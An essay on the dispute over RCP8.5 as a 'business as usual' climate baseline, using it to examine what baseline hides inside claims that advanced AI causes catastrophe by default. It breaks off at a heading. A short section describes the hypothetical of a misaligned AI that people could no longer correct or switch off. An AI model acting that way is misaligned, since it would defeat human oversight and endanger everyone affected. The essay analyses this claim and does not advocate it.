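# The climate "business as usual" dispute and the choice of baseline in claims of AI catastrophe

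## What a baseline is and why it matters for claims about AI catastrophe

A baseline is the future against which people measure the effect of a policy, or the harm from doing nothing. Anyone who says that a problem will kill a certain number of people "if we don't act" is using one, even if they don't describe it. For more than a decade, many climate researchers treated RCP8.5, the highest of four climate pathways that modellers published in 2011, as what to expect without climate policy. Critics answered that this made the projected harm too large. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who design such scenarios, have since judged emissions that high implausible in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), citing the cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and the recent course of emissions.

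Some people warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to catastrophe "by default". That default is also a baseline, though it is seldom obvious what it leaves out. Climate researchers have debated the same problem at length and with numbers, so most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### Scenarios, forecasts and baselines

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future might go. Its makers don't assign it a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the word in roughly this way. According to the IPCC's glossary, *Annex I* (2022), a scenario is based on coherent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts".

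A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a stated probability. California's utilities regulator, CPUC, distinguishes forecasts from projections in a reference sheet of climate terms. A climate forecast starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates how it will actually develop, while a projection gives the climate's simulated response to an emissions scenario. "Three degrees of warming by 2100" could be either. If emissions turn out much lower than assumed, the forecast was wrong, but the projection may still be correct for the scenario it assumed.

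People easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. The modellers behind RCP8.5 never offered it as a forecast, but Eos reported that in May 2026 President Trump responded to the scenario designers' paper by writing that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

Scenarios can still be criticised as too unlikely, even when nobody assigns them probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues require each of their scenarios to be plausible, meaning that it has a non-negligible likelihood of happening, though they admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement. They decline to give probabilities for individual scenarios, but they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than the ones in between.

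The word "baseline" describes a scenario's role in a comparison, and quite different scenarios can fill that role. The IPCC editors, who also use the term "reference scenario", allow a baseline to assume either no climate policy at all or the policies in place or planned when the study began. In research on how far humans have already changed the climate, the baseline is a hypothetical past without human greenhouse gas emissions.

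Two kinds of baseline matter most here. A no-policy baseline assumes no action aimed at the problem, sometimes leaving out even action already taken. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, points out that two earlier families of climate scenarios left out even existing commitments such as the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to cut emissions. A current-policy baseline keeps the policies now in force and adds none. One example is the "Medium" scenario of Van Vuuren and colleagues, which holds climate policy as it stood in 2025. It counts only what governments are officially carrying out and ignores pledges and net-zero announcements with no policy behind them. Technology keeps changing in this scenario, and governments can still change their policies in other areas.

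### What "business as usual" can mean

"Business as usual" sounds like a baseline that everyone would recognise, but people have used it for at least four different futures.

"Business as usual" can mean a world in which no government ever acts on the problem, or one in which today's policies stay exactly as they are. The IPCC editors record the second sense, with no additional policies and with social and economic development following recent trends. They add that the term is going out of use, which may be for the best, because an older glossary mixed the two meanings. IPCC (2014) defined baseline scenarios as assuming no climate measures beyond those in force, legislated or planned, but then treated "baseline scenario" as interchangeable with "no policy scenario".

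In ordinary speech, "business as usual" means what will probably happen. That is a forecast, and it differs from a frozen-policy scenario because governments rarely leave their policies unchanged for 75 years. They tighten rules, repeal them, or fail to enforce them. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn readers not to take their frozen-policy scenario as the "most likely" one. To say what is most likely, they would have had to guess at the politics of the 2060s, which a current-policy baseline avoids.

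The same group's "High" scenario is a worst case, in which countries roll back their climate policies and emissions run as high as is still plausible. Its designers state that it is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They probably said so because of RCP8.5, which began as a high-end no-policy scenario but came to be used as business as usual in hundreds of papers. Hausfather notes that the great majority of other no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. A future in which nobody acts may therefore not come anywhere near the worst case.

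### An example from the roads

Suppose an American official wants to know how many lives a new law would save if it got every driver and passenger to buckle up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) that seat belts saved 14,955 people aged five and over in 2017, and could have saved another 2,549 if everyone in a fatal crash had worn one. The law would therefore save 2,549 lives a year compared with belt use as it was in 2017, but would appear to save 17,504, nearly seven times as many, compared with nobody wearing a belt. Most of those 17,504 people would survive without the law because they already wear belts.

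Neither figure shows what would happen without the seat-belt laws already in force. NHTSA counts belts worn, whatever people's reasons for wearing them. If every state repealed its belt law, cars would still have belts and many people would keep wearing them out of habit or good sense. Deaths would presumably rise, but by less than 14,955, and someone would have to estimate by how much.

The same difficulty arises with federal vehicle safety standards as a whole. About 36,000 people died on US roads in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety*. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA estimated that its standards prevented about 40,000 further deaths that year. A baseline without any of that safety equipment would therefore be about 76,000 deaths.

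But carmakers met some of those standards voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates what manufacturers did voluntarily from what the rules brought about, and attributes 63% of the net benefits to the rules. That percentage describes money over 52 years, so it is only a rough guide to deaths in a single year. If it held for 2019, the rules would account for about 25,000 of the 40,000 deaths prevented, and a world without the rules would have had about 61,000 deaths, 15,000 fewer than a world without the safety equipment.

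Holding the death rate at its 1970 level gives a much bigger number than any of these. According to NHTSA, the death rate on US roads in 2019 was a quarter of the 1970 rate, so someone who held the 1970 rate fixed and correctly predicted the growth in traffic would have projected about 144,000 deaths, four times the real figure. That projection leaves out every improvement since 1970 in cars, roads, hospitals and drivers' habits, but in 1970 it would have looked cautious because it assumed no change. All four totals (36,000, 61,000, 76,000 and 144,000) are for 2019, and the smallest is the actual number of deaths.

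I would be wrong to conclude from this that no-policy baselines are a mistake, and NHTSA's own work shows why.

 

To find out whether half a century of standards was worth its cost of roughly $1 trillion, the agency compared what happened on the roads with what would have happened without the standards, and estimated the benefits at $17.3 trillion. A no-policy baseline suits that question, but it would be wrong to use the 76,000 figure to claim that this many people will die next year unless Congress passes a new law.

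### From emissions to damage

In climate research, choosing a baseline is the first of several steps in estimating damage. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use, turn assumptions about population, growth, technology and policy into emissions. Some of these emissions stay in the air and trap heat. Researchers express the extra heat from greenhouse gases and other factors as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre, and the 8.5 in RCP8.5 is its forcing in 2100. How much the planet warms in response depends on climate sensitivity. *Annex I* to the IPCC's synthesis report defines the usual measure of this as the change in surface temperature, once the climate has settled, after carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Warming brings hazards such as heatwaves and floods, and the damage they do depends on who and what is in their path and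 how well prepared they are.

Choosing a baseline still leaves the outcome uncertain, because later steps, such as how much the climate warms in response to emissions, are uncertain too. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the Medium scenario, which freezes current policy, through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The middle result for 2100 was 2.9°C above the 1850–1900 average, with a 5–95% range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. For the High scenario, which assumes policy is rolled back, the middle result was 3.3°C. The 0.4°C gap between the two scenarios is much smaller than the range within either one.

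Researchers make a second choice of baseline when they estimate the harm from climate change. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the modelling teams to leave this harm out of their scenarios, so the economies in them grow as though warming did no damage. They did this because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate the harm and would otherwise count it twice. Those researchers must then decide how far people will adapt. A study of flood losses that assumes no city will build a sea wall for 80 years has a no-policy baseline for adaptation, even if its emissions come from a current-policy scenario.

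### The claim about AI

The default-catastrophe claim is that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or permanent loss of control unless people do more to prevent it. The usual reason given is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. Proponents argue that if such a system were capable enough, people could no longer correct it or switch it off.

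The claim that AI would lead to catastrophe without "further" safety work can express very different forecasts, depending on the baseline. AI developers already do some safety work for commercial, legal or reputational reasons, without new rules, much as carmakers met some safety standards voluntarily. One version of the claim excludes this ordinary safety work and describes what an advanced system would do if nobody had tried to make it safe. In another version, catastrophe follows even with that work and the laws already in force.

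The baseline is harder to see in a claim about AI extinction than in a forecast of road deaths or warming. Changing the baseline changes the number of deaths or degrees in a forecast, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so a different baseline changes its probability instead. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five might mean the chance if developers and governments do nothing more, or the chance after allowing for everything they will probably do.

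A baseline for AI also needs an assumption about how fast the technology improves, just as a climate baseline needs one about coal. Leaving out safety work that will happen makes the danger look too large, while assuming slow progress that turns out fast can make it look too small. Critics of RCP8.5 complained of the first error, saying that researchers had measured harm against a world that was never the likely one. The claim that AI leads to catastrophe by default may have the same problem if it assumes a no-policy future that nobody should expect.

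## How RCP8.5 was built and came to be called business as usual

The modellers who produced RCP8.5 were trying to save time. Until then, climate researchers had worked in sequence, with each group waiting for the one before it. Energy and economic modellers wrote storylines about future societies and calculated their emissions, climate modellers calculated the resulting warming, and a third group estimated the damage. Work on the scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 began in 1997, but a fairly complete set of climate results from them appeared only in time for the IPCC's 2007 assessment. By then climate modellers had newer models, so that assessment contained new climate projections alongside impact studies based on older ones.

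Moss, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, described a way for climate modellers to start work without waiting for new socioeconomic storylines. Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas will be in the air, but not which social and economic conditions put it there. The same radiative forcing can come from a large, poor population that wastes energy or a smaller, richer one that uses a lot of it. Researchers would therefore start by picking a few forcing levels for 2100, find one published scenario that reached each level, and pass its emissions and concentrations to the climate modellers straight away. Meanwhile, energy and economic modellers would write new storylines and work out which kinds of society could lead to each level. The two groups would then combine their results.

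The plan was also meant to save computing time. According to the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts, and Response* (2008), the report of the main planning meeting, climate modellers had been repeating their runs whenever the social assumptions changed, although the changes seldom made a detectable difference to the simulated climate. The timetable was tight, with the pathways due in September 2008, the storylines in the third quarter of 2010 and the finished combination in the spring of 2012, ahead of an IPCC assessment in 2013. One of the climate scientists who run the blog RealClimate (2026) thinks the modellers were right to split the task, because they had no time to start from scratch.

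### Choosing the four pathways

In September 2007 more than 130 researchers and officials met at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands to discuss which pathways to use. The IPCC had asked for a set compatible with the full range of published scenarios, from strict climate policy to none. Climate model runs take a lot of computing time, so the set had to be small. The pathways also had to be far enough apart that their effects in the models could be distinguished from the natural variability of the climate. The planners wanted an even number because people who see three or five scenarios tend to take the middle one as the best estimate. They settled on four, which left no middle scenario to pick, but many readers later took the highest one as the best estimate.

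| Pathway | Forcing over time (watts per square metre) | CO₂-equivalent concentration (parts per million) | Model | Climate policy in the model run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | Passes 8.5 by 2100 and keeps rising | About 1,370 in 2100 | MESSAGE (Austria) | None |
| RCP6.0 | Levels off at about 6 after 2100 | About 850 | AIM (Japan) | Yes |
| RCP4.5 | Levels off at about 4.5 after 2100 | About 650 | GCAM (United States) | Yes |
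| RCP2.6 | Peaks at about 3 before 2100, then falls | Peak of about 490 | IMAGE (Netherlands) | Yes |

The planners converted forcing into concentration with a simple formula:

C = 278 × e^(F ÷ 5.325)

Here F is the forcing in watts per square metre, and 278 is the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million. C is the concentration of carbon dioxide that would, on its own, have the same effect as all the greenhouse gases and other factors together. For a forcing of 8.5, C is about 1,370 parts per million, nearly five times the pre-industrial level. Each doubling of the concentration adds the same forcing, about 3.7 watts per square metre.

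"RCP" stands for "representative concentration pathway". The IPCC had asked for "benchmark" scenarios, but the planners dropped that word because it implied that the chosen scenarios had a special status. "Representative" meant that each pathway stood for a larger group of published scenarios with similar emissions and forcing.

The planners drew on a review of 324 published scenarios, 147 of them baselines and 177 in which policy stabilises the climate. Few covered every gas, particle and change in land use that a climate model needs. Moss and colleagues report that only 32 met the criteria and came with data in the right format. The planners chose one of these for each level, each from a different modelling group.

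RCP8.5 had higher carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry than about 90% of the published no-policy scenarios. Most of those scenarios ended the century much closer to RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5.

A scenario's percentile in the literature doesn't show how likely it is. A tenth of the scenarios lay above RCP8.5, but the IPCC report warns that comparison exercises, in which several teams follow common specifications, had strongly influenced the collection, as had a wish for continuity with earlier experiments. Nothing in the selection suggested that RCP8.5 was the expected future either, and the planners stated that none of the four RCPs was a "best guess".

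### The society behind the number

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the society that produces these emissions. Riahi and colleagues adapted RCP8.5 from a scenario that some of them had published in 2007, itself a revision of A2, one of the IPCC's scenarios from 2000. They updated the starting year and the near-term energy trends but, with few exceptions, kept the older assumptions about people, economies, resources and technology.

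In this scenario, the population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Income per person grows slowly, to about $20,000 a year in 2005 prices, well below the median of other published scenarios. The income gap between poor and rich countries narrows only a little. Countries aim for self-sufficiency and trade little energy or technology, so each region relies on its own fuels.

Technology also improves slowly, especially technology that could replace fossil fuels. Riahi and colleagues assumed "learning rates" below 10% for renewable energy, meaning that its cost falls by less than 10% each time installed capacity doubles. Fossil fuels therefore stay cheaper, and as ordinary oil and gas run short, companies turn to tar sands, oil shale and liquid fuel made from coal. Energy use nearly triples over the century and coal use rises almost tenfold, which critics later called impossible or at least very unlikely.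 Greenhouse gas emissions triple, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

In RCP8.5, fossil fuel technology improves a good deal, and nuclear power and biomass supply a large part of the electricity after 2050. The scenario also includes environmental policy. Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would fully carry out the air pollution laws already in force or planned up to 2030, and that regions would then tighten their rules once income passed $5,000 per person. As a result, power stations emit almost no sulphur dioxide by 2100, although their carbon dioxide emissions keep rising.

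RCP8.5 is a no-policy baseline for the climate but something more optimistic than a current-policy baseline for air pollution. Riahi and colleagues treated the two differently because many countries already had air quality laws, while climate policy had hardly begun. They caution readers not to assume that air pollution would fall without policy. A similar warning about carbon dioxide might have been useful, since a reader in 2020 could easily have assumed that a scenario with so many existing laws also included the existing climate laws.

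### Emissions as a product of four factors

A short formula shows how these assumptions combine. Energy researchers call it the Kaya identity:

CO₂ emissions = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

The formula is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except CO₂. It is useful because it separates four things a modeller has to make assumptions about: population, income per person, the energy needed to produce a dollar of income, and the CO₂ emitted per unit of energy.

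Riahi and colleagues give enough figures to roughly estimate the factors for RCP8.5. The population doubles, from about 6 billion in 2000 to 12 billion in 2100. Energy per dollar of income falls by 0.5% a year, to 61% of its starting value after a century (0.995¹⁰⁰). Since total energy use grows almost threefold, total income must grow about fivefold (3 ÷ 0.61), or two and a half times per person. Emissions also triple, so the carbon dioxide from each unit of energy can't change much.

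The rate of 0.5% a year is a pessimistic choice. Riahi and colleagues put the average from 1940 to 2000 at about 1% a year. At 1%, energy per dollar would fall to 37% of its starting value over the century.

| Factor in 2100, relative to 2000 | RCP8.5 | With the historical rate of efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Income per person | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Energy per dollar of income | 0.61 | 0.37 |
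| CO₂ per unit of energy | About 1 | About 1 |
| CO₂ emissions | About 3 | About 1.8 |

Changing one factor by half a percentage point a year changes emissions in 2100 by about 40%. If the population also stopped at 9 billion, emissions would be only about 1.4 times their level in 2000, even without any climate policy. This is rough arithmetic, and in reality the factors move together. Faster technical progress would probably also make people richer, and they would spend some of the extra money on energy. But it shows that RCP8.5 needed several unfavourable assumptions at once.

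Detlef van Vuuren, who was closely involved in designing both the 2011 pathways and their 2026 replacements, made a point similar to Hausfather's. A modeller can reach a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre in many ways, such as with medium values for everything, with many people and low growth, or with few people and high growth. Several factors have to be high together to reach 8.5. Van Vuuren appealed to the central limit theorem, the statistical result that sums of many independent influences tend to cluster around the middle. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because population, income and technology aren't independent, but it is still a good reason to expect fewer routes to the extreme.

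### A second route to 8.5

The new social storylines came out in 2017 as the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Modellers ran them through several integrated assessment models, first without climate policy and then with increasing amounts of it. The no-policy runs ended the century with a forcing of 5.0 to 8.5 watts per square metre. SSP2, the storyline with intermediate assumptions, reached about 6.5.

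Only one of the five storylines, SSP5, could produce a forcing of 8.5. According to Hausfather, Riahi and the other designers concluded that forcing this high "can only emerge under a relatively narrow range of circumstances". Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and one of the most persistent critics of RCP8.5, writes in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (2026) that the models behind the three lower pathways of 2011 could not reach 8.5 with any set of inputs.

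SSP5-8.5, the scenario that succeeded RCP8.5, describes almost the opposite society. The population peaks in the middle of the century and returns to about its present size by 2100, while the economy grows very fast and runs on fossil fuels. A different model, REMIND, generated the emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions at the end of the century are about 20% higher than in RCP8.5, but emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower, so the forcing is the same. Since SSP5-8.5 also has under 8 billion people in 2100, compared with 12 billion in RCP8.5, its carbon dioxide emissions per person are nearly twice as high.

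Moss and colleagues expected that different societies could reach the same forcing, and their plan depended on it. This makes it hard to tell from the forcing alone how much people would suffer. Twelve billion people on modest incomes would cope with a heatwave or a flood much less well than 8 billion rich people, but either population could produce a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre.

Pielke describes dozens of studies that pair a forcing of 8.5 with SSP3, a storyline about a poor and divided world. The results are alarming because people in SSP3 have little money to adapt. But SSP3 didn't produce a forcing of 8.5 in the models, and the storylines' designers had flagged the combination as implausible.

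### How the qualifier got lost

The phrase "business as usual" comes from the modellers. Riahi and colleagues conclude that, compared with the rest of the literature, RCP8.5 is "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Earlier in the paper they call it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", with a large population, low incomes and high energy use. Both times, "business as usual" refers to the whole class of scenarios without climate policy, and the other words place RCP8.5 near the top of that class. Later writers dropped "high-emission" from the description. Riahi told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

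Clearer wording might not have been enough, because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that gave researchers a future modelled without climate policy. RCP6.0 could have served as a medium baseline, since its emissions were similar to those of many no-policy scenarios, and its designers pointed this out. But the model run that produced it included climate policy, which made it an odd choice for studying what happens without any.

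Moss and colleagues had warned against treating RCP8.5 as the future without climate policy and the other three pathways as the same future with it. They wrote that RCP8.5 could not serve as the reference for the others because it rested on different assumptions about society, technology and the natural world. For example, if one pathway has 12 billion people and another has 9 billion, emissions will be a quarter lower in the second, all else equal, even without climate policy. Anyone who subtracts one pathway from the other will wrongly attribute that difference to policy.

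The RCP8.5 paper itself includes a proper comparison. Its authors, Riahi and colleagues, kept the scenario's model, population and economy, and imposed limits on greenhouse gas emissions. RCP8.5 emits about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. Holding the forcing to 6 watts per square metre meant avoiding about 40% of that, holding it to 4.5 meant avoiding 60%, and holding it to 2.6 meant avoiding 87%. The limits cause the difference between these runs, so RCP8.5 is a good baseline for them. Riahi and colleagues added that starting from a different no-policy scenario would have changed both the measures needed and their cost.

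Few people followed that example. According to Pielke, the 2018 US National Climate Assessment used RCP8.5 as the reference case and RCP4.5 to represent successful policy.

The delay to the storylines made the mistake easier to make. The public database for the four pathways contained emissions, concentrations and land use, but the designers left out population and income because they expected the storylines to follow soon. A biologist or hydrologist who downloaded the data for RCP8.5 would not have learned that it assumed a population of 12 billion unless they also read the paper. The storylines appeared about five years late, by Hausfather's estimate, and missed the IPCC assessment of 2013 and 2014. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that the planned integration "never really happened" and that very few modellers on either side still understood why the two sets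 of scenarios existed.

Climate modellers had their own reason to prefer RCP8.5. Its large forcing produces large changes, which are easier to distinguish from the natural year-to-year variation in temperature, rainfall and storms. The IPCC report of 2008 accordingly records that climate modellers with limited computing time should run the highest and lowest pathways first, then RCP4.5, and last RCP6.0, the pathway that most resembled a medium no-policy future.

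This was a sensible order for studying the climate. A researcher studying how the monsoon responds to warming wants a scenario with a lot of warming, and it hardly matters whether anyone will burn that much coal. Problems arose when others used the same simulations to plan sea walls or estimate economic losses. They needed a likely future, or at least a likely range, but the scenario with the most simulations was one that climate modellers had favoured because it produced a strong signal.

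The IPCC may have narrowed the choice further. Pielke's 2023 article *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic* compares two ranges the IPCC published for emissions in 2100 without climate policy. The range at the 2007 meeting was about 20 to 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In the 2013 and 2014 assessment, it was about 50 to 105 billion. Pielke says he does not know why the low scenarios were missing from the later range.

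The planners had already described RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 in 2008 as pathways that stabilise the forcing, so Pielke's further argument that the assessment turned them from baselines into policy scenarios is harder to accept. The emissions in both pathways did fall within the range of published no-policy scenarios, though. The disappearance of the lower no-policy scenarios is the better point, because it made RCP8.5 look less extreme beside those that remained.

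### How often researchers used RCP8.5

Pielke and Justin Ritchie, who studies energy scenarios, counted references to RCP8.5 in climate reports. According to Pielke, it accounted for about a third of all references to the four pathways in the IPCC assessment of 2013 and 2014, nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the ocean and frozen regions, and more than half in the US assessment of 2018.

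Equal mention of all four pathways may be the wrong standard for judging these figures. It would give each pathway 25%, which makes the first figure only a little high and the other two very high. But a modelling team that followed the order recommended in 2008 and could do only two runs would have used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6, and half of its references would have been to RCP8.5. So a share of 50% or 60% doesn't by itself show that anybody mistook the scenario for a forecast.

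By Pielke's count, researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day that invoked RCP8.5 by early 2020. In the first months of 2026, they published about 30 a day that invoked either RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Pielke also counts about 7,500 articles with RCP8.5 since the start of 2025, or about 15 a day, so SSP5-8.5 presumably accounts for a good part of the 2026 figure.

These numbers measure how widely the scenario was used, and it is hard to think of another set of assumptions about 2100 that has been used as much. They are less informative about how often it was misused, because a study that uses RCP8.5 to get a strong signal, or labels it a worst case, counts the same as one that calls it business as usual. Someone would have to read the papers to tell these uses apart.

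Estimates of how many papers misused RCP8.5 differ widely. Hausfather wrote in 2019 of hundreds of papers that called it business as usual. Pielke wrote in 2023 of tens of thousands that used it as a baseline and a lower pathway to represent policy success. Pielke's number should be larger, because using RCP8.5 as a baseline is broader than calling it business as usual and four more years of papers had come out. Still, at 20 papers a day, it takes almost three years to reach 20,000 that mention RCP8.5 for any reason. A large share of those papers may have made the same mistake, as Pielke's estimate requires, but the counts of references don't establish that.

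### Institutional failure or poor communication

Hausfather calls the episode something of a breakdown in communication between energy modellers and climate modellers. In his account, the energy modellers knew and wrote that RCP8.5 was a high-end scenario, but the message didn't reach the people who used it. RealClimate similarly says that climate modellers needed a low, a middle and a high case, and that the reasons behind a pathway's shape are a secondary concern for them.

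In *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, Pielke and Ritchie (2020) attribute the misuse to how the field worked. One cause they give is that researchers in different disciplines made competing demands on the same scenarios, and ended up confusing those meant for exploring the climate with those meant for guiding policy. Pielke's later summary adds what the two call a "plausibility vacuum". Under the old sequence, researchers had to derive a high forcing from an account of population, wealth and energy that an economist or an engineer could challenge. Once researchers chose the forcing first, nobody had to show that a believable society could produce it.

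The planners took each pathway from a published scenario that described a complete society, and RCP8.5 assumed a population of 12 billion from the start. But users didn't see these assumptions, so in practice the effect was much the same as if there had been none.

Pielke also cites incentives, since striking results appeal to journal editors, university press offices and reporters, and RCP8.5 gave the most striking ones. The IPCC then emphasised RCP8.5 because it was prominent in the literature. Pielke thinks it unlikely that anyone promoted the scenario as a tactic, and he and Ritchie don't allege bad faith. They quote a participant in the planning who hadn't realised that the pathways "can start a life of their own".

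The two accounts disagree most about the IPCC. Pielke writes that it oversaw and directed the creation of the scenarios, and so shaped the literature it was supposed to assess. The IPCC decided in 2006 to leave the development of scenarios to researchers, and described its role as "catalytic". The IPCC's documents give some support to both accounts. It called the 2007 meeting, specified the range the pathways should cover and asked for them in time for its next assessment. Modelling groups outside the organisation built the scenarios, and their consortium assembled the list of candidates. "Directed" therefore seems too strong, but the IPCC did more than catalyse the work, because it set the specification and the deadline.

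In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Pielke and Ritchie called the misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity so far. Critics replied in the same magazine, in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, that this was "wildly off base". "Integrity" is a strange word to use here, because Pielke and Ritchie themselves attribute the mistake to naming schemes, missing alternatives and the habits of institutions.

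Poor communication explains how the mistake began better than why it lasted. Moss and colleagues published their warning in the widely read journal *Nature* in 2010. By 2017, the work on the storylines had shown how few societies could reach 8.5, and in 2019 both Riahi and van Vuuren explained publicly what they had meant. If researchers had simply misunderstood, at least some should have switched to a lower baseline at that point. Perhaps some did; the reference counts wouldn't show it. But the organisers of the next round of climate model runs had a decade of RCP8.5 results and wanted new ones they could compare with them. According to Pielke, they gave SSP5-8.5 the highest priority.

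## How the choice of baseline changes projected harm

Anyone who wanted to estimate the damage from climate change could therefore find more simulations of a very hot world than of a moderately warm one. How much this raised the estimates depends on how quickly damage grows with warming. It also depends on what the researcher wanted to know, because the harm from inaction and the benefit of a policy are different sums:

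Harm from inaction = damage in the baseline

Benefit of a policy = damage in the baseline − damage with the policy

Economists often assume that damage grows with the square of warming, so twice the warming does four times the damage. Hausfather ran SSP5-8.5 through the same simple climate model as the 2026 scenarios and got 4.7°C of warming in 2100, compared with 2.9°C for the Medium scenario, which freezes current policy. Under the squared-damage assumption, someone who uses SSP5-8.5 as the baseline will project 2.6 times as much harm from inaction as someone who uses current policy, even if they agree about everything else. The High scenario, with 3.3°C of warming, would cause about half the damage of SSP5-8.5.

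The choice of baseline can change the projected benefit of a policy by more than it changes the projected harm. Suppose governments could hold warming to 1.8°C, as in the Low scenario of 2026. The remaining damage would be 3.2 on the same scale (1.8 squared). They would prevent 18.9 units of damage if the world was heading for SSP5-8.5, but only 5.2 if it was heading for the Medium scenario. The benefit is therefore 3.6 times as large with the higher baseline. This ratio is larger than the ratio for harm because subtracting the same remaining damage from both totals increases the ratio between them.

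Few governments can choose the world's temperature, though. One country's policy might lower warming by a tenth of a degree, and its benefit is the damage that last tenth would have done. If damage grows with the square of warming, the last tenth does 1.6 times as much damage at 4.7°C as at 2.9°C. If damage is proportional to warming, every tenth of a degree does the same amount, so the choice of baseline doesn't change the policy's benefit.

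The table shows each result with SSP5-8.5 as the baseline, divided by the same result with current policy.

| Damage grows with | Harm from inaction | Benefit of holding warming to 1.8°C | Benefit of lowering warming by 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| The square of warming | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| The cube of warming | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

These figures count warming from 1850–1900, so they include damage that has already happened. Leaving that damage out makes the choice of baseline matter more. *A temperature binning approach for multi-sector climate impact analysis* (Sarofim, Martinich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the world was 0.61°C warmer in 1986–2005 than in 1850–1900. Measured from 1986–2005, the two scenarios warm by about 4.1°C and 2.3°C, and the ratio of their squares rises from 2.6 to 3.2.

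How strongly the climate responds to emissions affects projected damage about as much as the choice of baseline does. If damage grows with the square of warming, it is 3.1 times as high at the top of Hausfather's range for the Medium scenario (3.9°C) as at the bottom (2.2°C). But the climate could be more or less sensitive than expected, whereas replacing current policy with SSP5-8.5 always raises the estimate.

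### Two sets of American numbers

In *Estimating economic damage from climate change in the United States* (2017), Hsiang, Kopp and colleagues built their estimate up from 3,143 counties. They gathered studies of how past heat and rain had affected Americans, such as how many more people died on hot days or how many fewer hours people worked. They combined the findings into curves relating weather to its effects, then applied these to simulated daily weather under RCP2.6, RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. They used separate models for energy costs and coastal storms. They kept the population and economy as they were in 2012, so the pathways differed only in climate.

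Adding up agriculture, crime, storms, energy, deaths and labour, Hsiang and colleagues fitted a damage function, a formula that turns warming into losses:

Annual damage (% of GDP) = 0.283 × ΔT + 0.146 × ΔT²

ΔT is global warming in degrees Celsius since 1981–2010. After subtracting about 0.6°C for earlier warming, the formula gives annual damage by 2100 of 3.6% of GDP under SSP5-8.5 and 1.4% under the Medium scenario. The ratio of 2.5 is close to what the simple square rule gives. The formula's estimates fall in the middle of a wide range. At 4°C of warming, the researchers put the likely losses between 1.5% and 5.6%.

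That paper's abstract puts damage at roughly 1.2% of GDP per degree on average, an estimate that doesn't depend on an emissions scenario. It also projects that the poorest third of counties would probably lose between 2% and 20% of their income by late in the century "under business-as-usual emissions", by which the researchers meant RCP8.5. A reader who took that phrase at face value would think those counties were heading for such losses unless governments acted.

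The Fourth National Climate Assessment, which US federal agencies published in 2018, compared RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 sector by sector. It drew on research including the work of Hsiang and colleagues and a larger Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) project that covered more than 20 kinds of impact. By 2090, extreme temperatures would cost American workers $155 billion a year in wages under RCP8.5 and $80 billion under RCP4.5, a 48% reduction. *Human Health*, the Assessment's health chapter (Ebi, Balbus and colleagues, 2018), likewise reported health-related costs about 50% lower under RCP4.5.

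For coastal property, assuming that nobody adapts exaggerates the damage more than assuming RCP8.5 does. Without adaptation, storm surges and rising seas would cause tens to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year by the end of the century under RCP8.5. RCP4.5 would avoid less than a quarter of that damage, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly and lower emissions have much of their effect on sea level after 2100. Well-timed adaptation, such as building sea walls and adding sand to beaches, would avoid more than half.

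None of these sectors in the Assessment follows the square rule. Lost wages are 1.9 times as high under RCP8.5 as under RCP4.5, which is close to a proportional increase, and coastal damage rises by less.

Another drawback of comparing these two pathways is that it doesn't show what further policy would be worth, which depends on the harm avoided by cutting emissions below RCP4.5. Hausfather describes the Medium scenario as roughly similar in emissions to SSP2-4.5, the successor to RCP4.5, so the pathway that represented successful policy in the 2018 Assessment is now, in 2026, close to a current-policy baseline. The $80 billion in lost wages that remained after the imagined cuts is therefore a better estimate of the harm from adding no further policy. Americans should no longer expect most of the other $75 billion anyway, partly because of real progress and partly because the old baseline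 was too high.

### From the studies to the headlines

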